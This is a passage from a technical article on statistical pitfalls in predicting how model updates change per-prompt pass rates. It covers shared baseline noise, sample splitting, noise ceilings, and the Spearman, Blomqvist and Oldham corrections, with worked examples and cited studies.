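Zhang and colleagues solved this by randomly dividing the answers without the text into three parts and the answers with it into two. They used one of the three parts to measure the uncertainty, then paired each of the other two with a part from the answers with the text, which gave two independent estimates of the change, d₁ and d₂. Because their errors are independent, the product d₁d₂ averages to the square of the true change, whereas the square of a single noisy estimate averages to more than that. Averaged over 200 such divisions, the correlation fell to 0.21. Some of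 this remaining correlation is probably real, since simulations in which the text shifted every question's log-odds equally gave values between −0.02 and 0.04.

Separate samples also help when researchers select extreme items. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points on the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where the text seemed to lower it most, when measured on the same answers used to select those questions. The drop was 29.0 points when Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to select the questions and the other half to measure the drop. The second estimate is unbiased for the selected questions, but it probably understates the drop for the true worst tenth, because noisy selection misses some of those questions.

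### The noise ceiling

A low correlation on separate samples can mean that the predictor is poor or that the target is noisy. The noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor can be expected to reach, helps to distinguish the two. If the target is a true value s plus independent noise, a perfect predictor equals s, and its correlation with the target is

√(Var(s)/Var(target)) = √R,

where R is the target's reliability. To estimate R, researchers can measure the target on two halves of the data and correlate the halves across items. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full data is

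R = 2r/(1 + r),

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. A predictor with correlation ρ captures a fraction ρ²/R of the variance that can be explained.

A predictor's correlation with one half of the sample can exceed the correlation between the halves. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), language models predicted which survey questions would divide people most by ideology. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the results from half of the respondents, while the two halves' results had a correlation of only 0.35 with each other. This was possible because the predictions, unlike the other half's results, contained no sampling noise. With a correlation of 0.35 between the halves, the ceiling is √0.35, or about 0.59, for predicting the results from half of the sample and about 0.72 for predicting those from all of it.

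Noise in the predictor lowers the attainable correlation further, to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Zhang and colleagues estimated this limit at 0.43 for uncertainty and squared change, so their correlation of 0.21 was about half the attainable maximum.

The noise ceiling comes largely from neuroscience. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, point out that the usual version accounts only for noise in the test data and assumes unlimited training data. A predictor whose inputs contain the necessary information may therefore still fall short of the ceiling because it was fitted on too few examples.

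### Duan's eighteen training runs

Duan used both separate baselines and a noise ceiling in the study of gains on mathematics problems. Eight of the eighteen post-trained models came from the base model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (model A below), and ten came from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (model B). All but two of the eighteen were public models from various research groups. The main analysis covered problems that the base model solved at least once but in at most about 10% of attempts, which left 156 problems for A and 249 for B.

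To find the ceiling, Duan divided the training runs into two halves, averaged the gains on each problem within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Related runs could agree because one was copied from another, so Duan used only runs with separate origins, five for A and eight for B. The ceiling was 0.89 for A and 0.90 for B. The ceiling for B corresponds to a reliability of 0.81 and a correlation between halves of about 0.68.

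These ceilings are probably too high, because the calculation counts error in the shared baseline as agreement between runs, and a predictor can't capture that error without using the same base samples.

Duan therefore repeated the analysis with the separate baselines described earlier. For B, each side of a comparison had a baseline of only 64 samples, and the results are averages over ten random splits. For A, only one side had a new baseline.

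| | A, shared baseline | A, separate | B, shared baseline | B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling for the runs' average gain | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with a new run's gains: | | | | |
| Gains of another post-trained model | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

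Another post-trained model's gains were a better predictor than the larger model's pass rate, but using separate baselines shrank the lead from about 0.13 to 0.09 for A and from about 0.12 to 0.07 for B. In the main analysis, the 95% intervals for these leads extended about 0.1 in each direction, so the smaller leads may not be distinguishable from zero.

One of Duan's comparisons did not need separate baselines because the two base models have no samples in common, and so no shared baseline noise. On 152 problems that both models sometimes solved, the average gains from A had a correlation of only 0.25 with those from B. Much of what makes a problem improvable therefore seems to depend on the base model.

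### How much of the fall was false agreement?

Part of the fall is attenuation, because the separate baselines used fewer samples and so were noisier. The larger model's pass rate gives a rough measure of this attenuation, since it shares no samples with the baselines.

For A, the larger model's correlation fell to 74% of its original value. The same proportional fall would take the other post-trained model's correlation from 0.52 to 0.38, close to the 0.37 that Duan found. For B, the larger model's correlation fell to 95% of its original value. Both the predictor and the target had noisier baselines there, so the factor applies twice, which would take the other model's correlation from 0.34 to 0.31, compared with the actual 0.28. On this measure, attenuation explains nearly all of the fall for A and about half of it for B, although rounding in the published correlations makes the share for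 B very uncertain.

This comparison has a weakness for A. Problems that qualified through bad luck have inflated gains, and they tend to be ones that the base model solves fairly often and that a larger model is also likely to solve. The new baseline removes this false link between the larger model's results and the gains, so the fall in the larger model's predictive skill may not be entirely attenuation.

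Covariance gives a second estimate of the shared error, because independent noise does not change covariance on average. Duan calculated the average covariance between different runs' gains as a share of the variance of one run's gains. With separate baselines, this share fell from 0.28 to 0.24 for A and from 0.36 to 0.35 for B. Ignoring chance variation, the shared error therefore accounted for at most about 4% of the variance for A and 1% for B.

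Estimates based on the sample sizes are similar. Noise in the post-trained models' rates, each based on 64 samples, made up 5% of the variance for A and 7% for B. A baseline with 256 samples has less than a quarter of that noise, or under 2% of the variance for B. For A, 83 of the 156 problems had only 64 base samples, so the figure could be about 3%.

The false agreement was thus small in percentage points of gain, but it may matter more for the correlations in the table, which use ranks. If many problems have gains close to zero, an error of a point or two can change their order considerably. Most of the predictive skill of existing post-trained models seems to be real, but the correlation of 0.52 may overstate it, and 0.37 probably understates it.

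The same caution applies to pooling predictors. The correlation rose from 0.54 with one post-trained model from A as the predictor to 0.67 with seven. Averaging several models cancels out differences specific to each run, but not an error in their shared baseline. Some of the rise could come from that error, and some from including closely related runs.

### Reusing the same references

A forecast and an outcome can also share noise through the items they are ranked against. Ni, Medda and Okhrati (2026), in *When a High Score Is an Illusion*, studied scores that rank each item's forecast and outcome against those of other items, called references. A reference that happens to have both a low forecast and a low outcome raises the item's rank on both.

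In one simulation, each item belonged to one of two equally likely categories. The forecast and the outcome were each 1 with probability 0.8 in one category and 0.2 in the other. They were independent within each category, so the forecast gave no information about the outcome beyond the category. The test took each item's forecast rank and outcome rank, subtracted the expected rank for its category from each, multiplied the two differences, and checked whether the average product was above zero.

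Each of 1,000 simulated panels contained 400 groups of 64 items, and each item had the other 63 in its group as references. When the same references contributed to both ranks, the test falsely detected skill in 402 panels. When the product used only pairs of different references, the number fell to 41, close to the 50 expected at a 5% false positive rate.

The bias behind those 402 false positives was small. Two ranks that use the same reference have a covariance of 0.0225 from that reference, and dividing this by the 63 references leaves about 0.0004. With 400 groups, that is still about 1.4 standard errors, which makes a one-sided test reject about 41% of the time. Adding groups would make false positives more common, because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias.

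Those results used 8,192 training items to estimate each category's expected rank. With only 32, the test wrongly found skill in 677 panels with shared references and 527 with separate ones. A poor estimate distorts both ranks of every item in the category, and using separate references does not correct that distortion.

Separate references can add bias if the reference items are fixed instead of randomly drawn. Ni and colleagues show that a score with shared references can then be correct on average, while one with separate references is too high or too low. Using separate references may therefore not be a valid correction when a developer always ranks prompts against the same benchmark.

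### What splitting costs

With fewer samples in each block, the predictor is noisier, the ceiling is lower and the choice of items is less reliable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently researchers can identify difficult prompts, defined as those with a true success rate of at most 10%. It compared sets of prompts chosen from independent samples of the same model and calculated their overlap, the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 answers per prompt, and the paper projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242.

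More prompts can make up for some of the lost precision. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that when comparing models before and after training, adding prompts increased statistical power much more than drawing more answers per prompt. In the running example, a correlation of +0.14 is about 1.4 standard errors from zero with 100 prompts and about 4.5 with 1,000. But extra prompts don't reverse the attenuation, so the developer would become more certain that some skill exists without getting a better estimate of its strength.

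When the true differences are large, half the samples give precise enough estimates. Yang compared two competition problems, each of which a base model had solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved the first problem in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the second. Splitting the later attempts in half gave 53 and 52 successes out of 64 for the first problem, and none in either half for the second.

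### Errors that splitting leaves

Splitting removes only errors that vary independently from one sample to the next. Suppose the grader mistakenly rejects the base model's answers to some prompts, or a server setting makes some answers worse. Both base blocks then contain the same error. If these errors in the observed base rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across prompts and do not affect the updated model, they change the covariance between predictor and target by −0.05², or −0.0025, however many samples the developer draws. Without splitting, sampling noise would produce the same covariance at about 84 base samples per prompt.

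If the error affects the updated model equally, it cancels out of the shift and causes no such bias, so the main danger is errors that change between the two measurements.

**Answer format and length limits.** Model B often failed to finish with an answer in the required format, and post-training corrected this. The part of the gains common to different runs accounted for 87% of a single run's variance on all 395 rarely solved problems, but only 36% after Duan excluded problems with many unfinished answers. Separate samples would not have removed this effect, because the base model had the same trouble in every block. These gains are real for someone forecasting scores, but they are weak evidence of mathematical ability.

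Length limits can have a similar effect. In Yang's study, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of attempts with a limit of 8,000 tokens, compared with 12.2% for a post-trained version. At 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%. The shorter limit makes the base model look worse in both blocks and so inflates the apparent gain from training.

**Graders and prompt wording.** *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that a language model that grades answers may prefer those in its own style or those shown in a particular position. Changes in prompt formatting can also affect a model's output. If both blocks use the same grader and wording, they share any resulting error. The developer can test for this by using a different grader or a paraphrased prompt for the second block, although a large change in wording may also change what the test measures.

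**Server conditions.** When Xu and colleagues sent an unchanged model 64 requests at a time, its graded result changed on 16 of 200 problems between two runs at temperature zero. When they sent the requests one at a time, it changed on 4. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that when a server reuses cached computations, a benchmark score depends partly on which requests it handled earlier.

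Randomly dividing samples from one session leaves such conditions in both blocks. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) makes this distinction by describing its second set of answers as a separate half, not a later sample. Trials may also affect one another directly. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), running out of memory, disk space or permitted requests can make trials dependent. Drawing the blocks in separate sessions, and alternating between the old and new models within each session, reduces these problems.

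**The questions themselves.** Both blocks contain the same questions, so an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key affects both.

### When new samples are cheap

If a model is still available and gives short answers, sampling a new baseline takes little compute compared with the rest of a study. Duan had already drawn 576 or 768 answers per problem from model A and its eight post-trained versions, so 64 more added about 8 to 11%.

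A study that compares several training methods may already have separate baselines. Xu and colleagues note that each experiment usually begins by evaluating the same untrained model. Their experiments included eleven such evaluations on 60 competition problems, which gave 1,408 answers per problem at no extra cost. Repeating training with at least three random seeds cost them $282, but a claim about a training method in general still needs those repeats.

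Agent tests are harder to split because each attempt can take many steps. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran each configuration three times on 65 tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 23% and 51% of tasks scored zero in some runs and above zero in others. Using one run for the predictor and two for the baseline would leave both very noisy. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running each benchmark four times because infrastructure problems can cause large swings in single runs. Splitting four runs evenly would still leave two in each block.

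A simulator can restore a scene exactly, but *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* points out that a repeat on a physical robot can only start from the same intended set-up. Small differences in the scene then add to the variation between attempts.

If a provider has withdrawn the old model, the developer has to split stored samples, which requires a separate record of each attempt. According to *Rollout Cards* (2026), most public releases of agent results preserve only final outputs. Final outputs may be enough to recalculate a pass rate for each block, but not predictors that depend on the agent's intermediate steps. If only an average score for each item survives, the developer can't split the samples and has to estimate the noise covariance instead.

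## Correcting a correlation by formula

A developer who can't split the samples or draw new ones can still estimate the noise that the predictor and target share, and remove it by calculation. The formulas for this differ in their assumptions, and one that works well when errors are independent makes the problem worse when errors are shared.

### Subtracting the noise covariance

The most direct remedy is to estimate the noise covariance and subtract it from the observed covariance. In the running example, the noise covariance is −Var(e). For a prompt with observed base rate p̂ from n samples, an unbiased estimate of the noise variance is

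p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

and the developer averages this over all prompts. The divisor is n − 1 because p̂(1 − p̂) is on average slightly smaller than p(1 − p). The calculation needs only each prompt's average score and number of samples, so it works even if no record of the separate attempts survives.

Take the earlier update that moved each true rate away from 0.5 by a quarter of its distance. The observed covariance was −0.011 and the noise covariance −0.021, so the corrected covariance is

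−0.011 − (−0.021) = +0.010,

which is the true value and has the right sign.

The same approach works for any predictor that averages some feature of the base samples. For each prompt, the developer calculates the covariance between that feature and success across the samples, divides it by n, and reverses the sign, then averages the results over prompts. Suppose four of ten samples for a prompt end without an answer and three succeed. No sample can do both, so the covariance across the samples is −10 × 0.4 × 0.3/9, or about −0.133. The noise covariance between the no-answer rate and the shift is then about +0.013 for this prompt.

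Subtraction assumes that the samples are independent and that sampling is the only source of shared error. Like splitting, it misses errors that repeat in every sample, such as a grader's consistent mistakes. The formula also covers only predictors that are simple averages. For others, such as a trained classifier, the developer has to simulate the noise or use a placebo target.

Converting the corrected covariance to a correlation is harder because the developer must also remove the noise from both variances. The base rates have an observed variance of 0.061, of which 0.021 is noise, leaving 0.04. The shifts have an observed variance of about 0.0423, of which 0.0398 is noise, leaving 0.0025. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.010/√(0.04 × 0.0025) = 1, which is correct.

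With 100 prompts, however, the observed variance of the shifts has a standard error of about 0.006, more than twice the 0.0025 that the developer is trying to estimate. In roughly a third of such studies, the estimated true variance would be negative, so the correlation could not be calculated. The corrected covariance is more dependable, with a standard error of about 0.005 for 100 prompts and 0.0016 for 1,000.

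### Spearman's correction

Spearman's correction, from 1904, reverses attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(R_X R_Y).

Each reliability must refer to the same number of samples as the measure it corrects. When the developer used separate base samples in the example above, the observed correlation was +0.20. The reliability is 0.66 for the base rate and 0.06 for the shift, so the square root of their product is also 0.20, and the corrected correlation is 1.

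The correction assumes that the errors in the predictor and target are independent. If they are not, dividing by the reliabilities gives

true correlation + Cov(e, u)/√(Var(X) Var(Y)).

Spearman's correction removes noise from the variances in the denominator but leaves the noise covariance in the numerator, so it enlarges the spurious correlation. In the earlier example, the update's shifts were unrelated to the base rate and had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the observed correlation was −0.38. The shift has a reliability of about 0.20, so the corrected correlation is −0.38/√(0.66 × 0.20), or about −1.05, which is stronger than a perfect correlation even though the predictor is useless. Subtracting the noise covariance before dividing gives the correct value of zero.

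Li and Ni (2026) demonstrate this failure in *Measured or Real?* with simulated objects that tend to keep moving in the same direction. Noise in one recorded position affects two consecutive movements with opposite signs, just as noise in the baseline affects the base rate and the shift. When they correlated consecutive movements within one recording, the estimates were wrong by 0.44 on average across 27 settings, and dividing by a reliability cannot remove this kind of error. When they took the two movements from separate recordings with independent noise and applied the correction, the average error fell to 0.0007.

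### Blomqvist's formula

Blomqvist's formula, from 1977, corrects the slope of change on baseline. Let b be the observed slope and k the share of the baseline's variance that comes from noise, which is 1 minus its reliability. The corrected slope is

(b + k)/(1 − k).

Adding k to b removes the noise covariance, and dividing by 1 − k corrects for the noise in the baseline's variance. The formula does not use the reliability of the shift, which is usually the lowest figure in the calculation. For the update that moved rates away from 0.5, b is −0.011/0.061 = −0.180 and k is 0.344. The corrected slope is 0.164/0.656 = 0.25, which matches the true slope because each shift is a quarter of the prompt's distance from 0.5.

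In medicine, k has to come from repeated measurements of the same people. Chiolero and colleagues found in simulations of children's body mass index that setting k too low removes too little of the bias. They also warn that several blood-pressure readings at one visit may miss variation between visits. An AI developer can calculate k from the sample counts, but that value also leaves out differences between sessions or servers.

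Critics have argued that the formula fails when individuals truly respond differently. Chiolero and colleagues tested this with 500 simulated children per study, whose growth rates varied either a little or a lot. Given the right error variance, the formula was accurate on average in both cases.

The criticism has more force when researchers use the slope to explain what a treatment does. Suppose an update partly reshuffles a model's behaviour. Each prompt's rate keeps 80% of its old distance from 0.5 and also receives a random change, large enough to keep the overall spread of the rates the same. Blomqvist's formula gives a slope of −0.2, which is right for forecasting, because high base rates do tend to fall. But the slope doesn't show that the update specifically suppresses common behaviours, because any random reshuffling that preserves the spread will produce a negative slope.

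### Oldham's method

Oldham proposed in 1962 that researchers correlate the change with the average of the before and after values, instead of with the baseline. In the running example, the noise covariance is then

Cov(f − e, (e + f)/2) = (Var(f) − Var(e))/2,

which is zero if both measurements are equally noisy. MRC CBU's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change* gives a small example with ten pairs of unrelated random numbers. The baseline had a correlation of 0.60 with the drop from baseline, but the correlation with Oldham's average was only 0.16.

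The full covariance between the change and the average is half the difference between the two observed variances, (Var(q̂) − Var(p̂))/2. Oldham's method therefore tests whether the items became more or less spread out, not whether the baseline predicts the change. The table shows the average result each method would give in the running example with ten shared base samples.

| Update | Observed slope | True slope | Blomqvist's slope | True correlation | Oldham's correlation |
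|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rates change | −0.34 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Shifts unrelated to base rate | −0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Partial reshuffling, same spread | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Rates move away from 0.5 | −0.18 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +1 | +0.20 |

In the second row, the update changes prompts by varying amounts unrelated to their base rates. This widens the spread, so Oldham's method gives a positive correlation where none exists. With 1,000 prompts, +0.09 is almost three standard errors from zero. Taking more samples per prompt makes the error worse, because less noise obscures the wider spread, and the correlation approaches +0.24. In the third row, the method fails to detect a real correlation because the spread stays the same.

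Comparing spreads can still be informative if the true variance falls. Changes unrelated to the baseline can only add to that variance, so a fall is evidence that high values tended to drop relative to low ones. Swinton (2023), in *The influence of baseline capability on intervention effects in strength and conditioning*, applied this reasoning to 421 training studies. Athletes' sprint times became less spread out after training, which Swinton took as evidence that those with better starting times improved less. The weights that people could squat or bench-press became more spread out, which Swinton treated as indeterminate.

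Even a fall in variance can have more than one explanation. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) point out in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* that the maximum score on a test of recovery after stroke can also reduce the variance of the scores. Pass rates cannot exceed 100%, so their variance can fall for the same reason.

Oldham's method also fails when researchers select items by their baseline values. In *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean*, Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues (2020) simulated a weight-loss programme that reduced body mass index by an amount unrelated to its initial value. In the full population, the method gave an average correlation of 0.00 and false positives in about 5% of simulations. When they included only people with an initial index of at least 30, the average correlation rose to 0.38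 and every simulation gave a false positive. In another simulation, the same selection made a true negative relation appear positive.

Adding a control group selected in the same way brought false positives back to around 5%, but the estimated effect size was still wrong. A developer who studies only the problems that a base model rarely solves faces the same difficulty, and could use a second sample from the unchanged model as the control group.

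### When correcting is worse than not correcting

Fontanari and Santos argue that common corrections for regression to the mean can do more harm than good. They mainly criticize a method that Berry and colleagues proposed in 1984, which later became popular in ecology. The method adds 1 − r to the observed slope, where r is the correlation between the before and after measurements, and requires no information about the noise.

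The method works if everyone truly changes by the same amount, because r can then fall below 1 only through measurement error. If people's true changes differ, r is below 1 even when the measurements are perfect. In the running example, if the developer had unlimited samples and the shifts were unrelated to the base rates, the observed slope would correctly be zero, but the method would change it to about +0.11. When noise dominates the data, the corrected slope approaches zero whatever the true effect is.

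Fontanari and Santos also criticise Blomqvist's formula, for a different reason. They simulated 1,000 blood-pressure studies of 100 patients each. The formula was right on average, but its estimates had about twice the variance of the uncorrected slopes. With fewer than 50 patients it sometimes gave extreme values, because it divides by the difference between the observed variance of the baseline and the error variance, and that difference was sometimes close to zero.

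In their figures for 100 patients, Blomqvist's formula had a smaller typical error than the uncorrected slope. When the true slope was zero, the typical error, including bias and chance variation, was about 0.14 with the formula and about 0.32 without it. The uncorrected slope's bias was −0.31. When the true slope was −0.5, the typical errors were about 0.13 with the formula and 0.18 without it. The case against Blomqvist's formula therefore applies to small samples and to studies where the noise variance is unknown.

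The choice of correction can matter a lot, as in a study of 111 blue tits that tested whether birds with longer telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, lose more telomere length over time. The uncorrected slope of loss on initial length was 0.77. Berry and colleagues' method gave −0.01, and Blomqvist's formula gave 0.52 (95% interval −0.32 to 1.08). Blomqvist's formula requires a value for the reliability of the measurements, here 0.479. With another published value, 0.398, the corrected slope would be 0.42.

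Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and checking whether its confidence interval contains R − 1, the slope expected when the true change does not depend on the baseline. For the update that moved rates away from 0.5, a developer with 1,000 prompts would find a slope of about −0.18, with an interval from −0.23 to −0.13. The interval excludes −0.34, the slope expected from noise alone, so the test would detect a real relation. This test is close to checking whether b + k in Blomqvist's formula is zero, so the two approaches should usually agree on whether a relation exists, but only Blomqvist's formula estimates its size.

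If the reliability is unknown, the researcher can report which values would change the conclusion. In data on 30 lizards, the lizards with the highest initial heat tolerance gained the least from brief exposure to heat, with a slope of −0.87. Noise alone could explain this if the reliability was at most 0.585, but not if it was 0.69, as it is for blood pressure.

### Correlations above one

Li and Ni found that Spearman's correction can also fail because the reliabilities it uses are estimates. They studied two measures of how difficult a training image is for a classifier. One is the size of the classifier's error early in training. The other is how much its probability for the correct label varies during training. Both change when researchers retrain the classifier with a new random seed.

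The images came from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of about 500 training images each. Within each class, Li and Ni averaged each measure over two seeds, correlated the two averages and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the most extreme value was about 24,000.

These values arise because an estimated reliability can be close to zero or negative. Li and Ni estimated reliability as 1 minus the ratio of the variation between seeds for the same image to the variation between images. By chance, this ratio can exceed 1, which makes the estimate negative. To avoid taking the square root of a negative number, they set a minimum of 10⁻⁹ for the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing by the square root of that minimum multiplies a correlation by about 32,000.

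It might seem safer to calculate the correlation from some seeds and the reliabilities from others. Li and Ni proved that the mean squared error remains infinite even then, if one counts only cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive. Call one of the estimates t. The other is below 1, so the square of the corrected correlation is at least r²/t, where r is the observed correlation. The proof assumes that the probability of t falling in a short interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's length. The average of 1/t is then at least a constant times

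∫₀^δ dt/t = ∞.

Using separate seeds makes r independent of t but does not keep t away from zero. The theorem holds for any number of items and does not require normally distributed noise. In practice, the problem matters mainly when there are few items and reliability is low, because the chance of an estimate near zero falls exponentially as items are added.

Separate seeds are also still necessary because two measures from the same training run have correlated errors, which inflate the corrected estimate. The error correlation was +0.28. Li and Ni simulated this effect with a true correlation of 0.7, a single-seed reliability of 0.5 and two seeds. An error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the corrected estimate, and one of 0.6 added 0.29. The earlier formula for shared errors gives almost the same figures. With a reliability of 0.5, the noise variance of one seed equals the true variance,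 and averaging two seeds halves it, so an error correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × ½ = 0.15.

For their best estimate, Li and Ni used all 50,000 images, took the two measures from different seeds, and used two further seeds for the reliabilities. The observed correlation was 0.64, and the corrected correlation was 0.88. With Spearman's plain correction, other choices among the same four seeds gave values from 0.89 to 0.98. When both measures came from the same seeds, the corrected correlation was 0.94. The difficulty measures are more reliable than those in the simulation, so shared errors should add only about 0.05 to the corrected correlation, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between choices of seeds.

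### Correcting, declining or collecting more samples

Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects a correlation only when each reliability is significantly above zero at the 10% level. Otherwise, it returns the observed correlation. To make the correction smaller, the rule divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates. It then limits the result to between −1 and 1. The rule also checks whether the noise varies with the score.

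The table shows the rule's mean squared error in simulations with three measurements per item and a reliability of 0.2 for their average.

| Items | True correlation | No correction | Li and Ni's rule | Cases declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 12% |

With 50 items, the rule rarely corrects the correlation, so it has little effect. When the true correlation is strong, this leaves a large error, whereas a method that chooses a minimum reliability by simulation had an error of only 0.29. With 500 items, the rule cuts the error by more than half.

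The rule assumes independent errors, so it does not guard against shared noise. In the example where Spearman's correction gave −1.05, both reliabilities would pass the test with 1,000 prompts, and the rule would give a correlation of about −0.93 for a useless predictor. Leaving the correlation uncorrected would not help either, because the observed value of −0.38 is also spurious. A developer with shared samples should therefore subtract the noise covariance before deciding whether to divide. If the reliabilities are too uncertain, the developer can report the corrected covariance with its confidence interval, which is enough to show whether a relation exists and its direction.

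The developer may need more data to learn how strong the relation is. In the same example, taking 100 samples per prompt from each model instead of ten would raise the reliability of the shift from 0.20 to 0.71 and shrink the false correlation from −0.38 to −0.09. Adding more prompts would only make the estimates of the noise covariance and reliabilities more precise.

If the old model is gone, the developer can still draw more samples from the updated one. Increasing the number from ten to 100 per prompt would cut the standard error of the corrected covariance by about a sixth. But extra samples from the updated model alone strengthen the uncorrected false correlation, so they help only if the developer subtracts the noise covariance.

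## When the noise depends on the true score

An observed pass rate is noisiest when the true rate p is 0.5 and has no noise when p is 0 or 1. This noise is signal-dependent because its variance, p(1 − p)/n for n samples, changes with the true rate. The table shows the size of the effect for prompts whose true rate is the same before and after an update, with ten samples from each model.

| True rate | Standard deviation of an observed rate | Average absolute shift | Chance of a shift of 20 points or more |
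|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.8 points | 18 points | 50% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 12.6 points | 14 points | 39% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 6.9 points | 7 points | 11% |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A prompt whose true score stays near 50% will usually seem to move further than one whose true score stays near 95%. This doesn't harm corrections that rely on averages, such as subtracting the noise covariance, but in other analyses it can create apparent skill even when the predictor and the target come from separate samples.

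### Corrections that use averages

When subtracting the noise covariance, the developer estimates each prompt's noise variance as p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). To see why this is right on average, start with the average of p̂(1 − p̂):

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = E[p̂] − E[p̂²] = p − (p² + p(1 − p)/n) = p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n.

Dividing both sides by n − 1 gives the noise variance:

E[p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)] = p(1 − p)/n.

This holds for every true rate, so the average over prompts is also unbiased for any mix of easy and hard prompts, however much the noise varies from prompt to prompt.

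The formula needs at least two samples per prompt. With one sample, p̂ is 0 or 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. No other formula would help, because with one answer per prompt we cannot tell whether all the prompts have a true rate of 0.5 or half have a rate of 0 and half have a rate of 1. The noise variance of a single answer is 0.25 in the first case and zero in the second.

To measure the effect of omitting this kind of correction, Wang drew five answers per question from the MATH500 data described earlier and estimated how much the difference between two models' true rates varies across questions. The uncorrected estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions does not help, because each one contributes the same kind of bias.

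The noise variance estimate is reliable only when averaged across prompts. If a prompt has a true rate of 0.5 and is sampled three times, all three samples agree 25% of the time, which makes its estimated variance zero. Weighting prompts by the inverse of their estimated noise variance would give such a prompt infinite weight.

### Predicting the size of a shift

Suppose the developer wants to predict how far each prompt's rate will move in either direction, so the target is the absolute shift, |q̂ − p̂|. They avoid shared noise by computing the predictor from a separate set of ten base samples, and forecast that prompts with rates near 50% will move most.

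This forecast will appear to work even if the update did nothing, because prompts near 50% have the noisiest shifts. Let the predictor be p̃(1 − p̃), where p̃ is the rate in the separate samples. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its correlation with the absolute shift is about 0.26. In the running example, the true rates are closer together, and the correlation is about 0.10 if they follow a bell-shaped distribution. With 1,000 prompts, that is still about three standard errors from zero.

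Separate samples don't solve the problem here, for the same reason as with the squared changes discussed earlier. The predictor contains real information about the true rate, which determines how large the target's error is likely to be. When the update has no effect and the rates are evenly spread, taking more samples raises the false correlation from 0.26 towards 0.33, because the predictor becomes more precise while the noise in the target still depends on the true rate in the same way.

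The developer can expose the problem with a placebo target. The developer draws three sets of ten samples from the base model, computes the predictor from one set, and uses the absolute difference between the other two as the target. Both of those sets come from the same model, yet the correlation again averages 0.26 or 0.10.

In Cacioli's model comparisons, the median absolute shift among questions that reliably changed was between 0.50 and 0.90. With ten answers per model, an unchanged question moves by 0.50 or more at most 4% of the time, so sampling noise cannot explain most of these changes. But 79% of the questions in one comparison and 72% in the other showed no reliable change, so a forecaster who tried to predict the size of the shift on every question would partly be predicting noise.

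The squared shift is easier to correct than the absolute shift. For each prompt, the developer calculates

(q̂ − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1),

which averages to the square of the true shift, (q − p)². If a behaviour appeared in three of ten base samples and five of ten updated samples, the result is 0.04 − 0.023 − 0.028, or about −0.011. A negative value makes no sense as a square, but the developer should keep it, because dropping negative values would bring the bias back. The predictor must still come from separate samples. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's product of two independent estimates of the change, described earlier, achieves the same thing by splitting the samples.

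No such formula exists for the absolute shift, |q − p|. The expected value of anything calculated from the counts of successes is a polynomial in p and q, but |q − p| is not a polynomial because it has a kink where the two rates are equal.

### Subtracting placebo skill

When a developer finds false skill on a placebo target, they may want to subtract the false skill from the skill on the real target. Whether this works depends on the scale.

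In the running example with ten shared base samples, suppose the update shifts the true rates by amounts that are unrelated to the base rate and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The base rate then has no real predictive value, so the difference between the real and placebo results should be zero.

| Measure of skill | Placebo | Real target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance, 10 samples | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0 |
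| Slope of shift on base rate, 10 samples | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0 |
| Correlation, 10 samples | −0.415 | −0.377 | +0.038 |
| Correlation, 100 samples | −0.158 | −0.086 | +0.072 |

Subtracting the correlations leaves a false remainder because each correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviation of its own target. The placebo shifts contain only noise, while the real shifts also contain true changes, so the same noise covariance produces a weaker correlation with the real shifts. The developer would conclude from the remainder that common behaviours tend to become slightly more common. Taking 100 samples instead of ten nearly doubles the remainder, which with 1,000 prompts would be more than two standard errors from zero.

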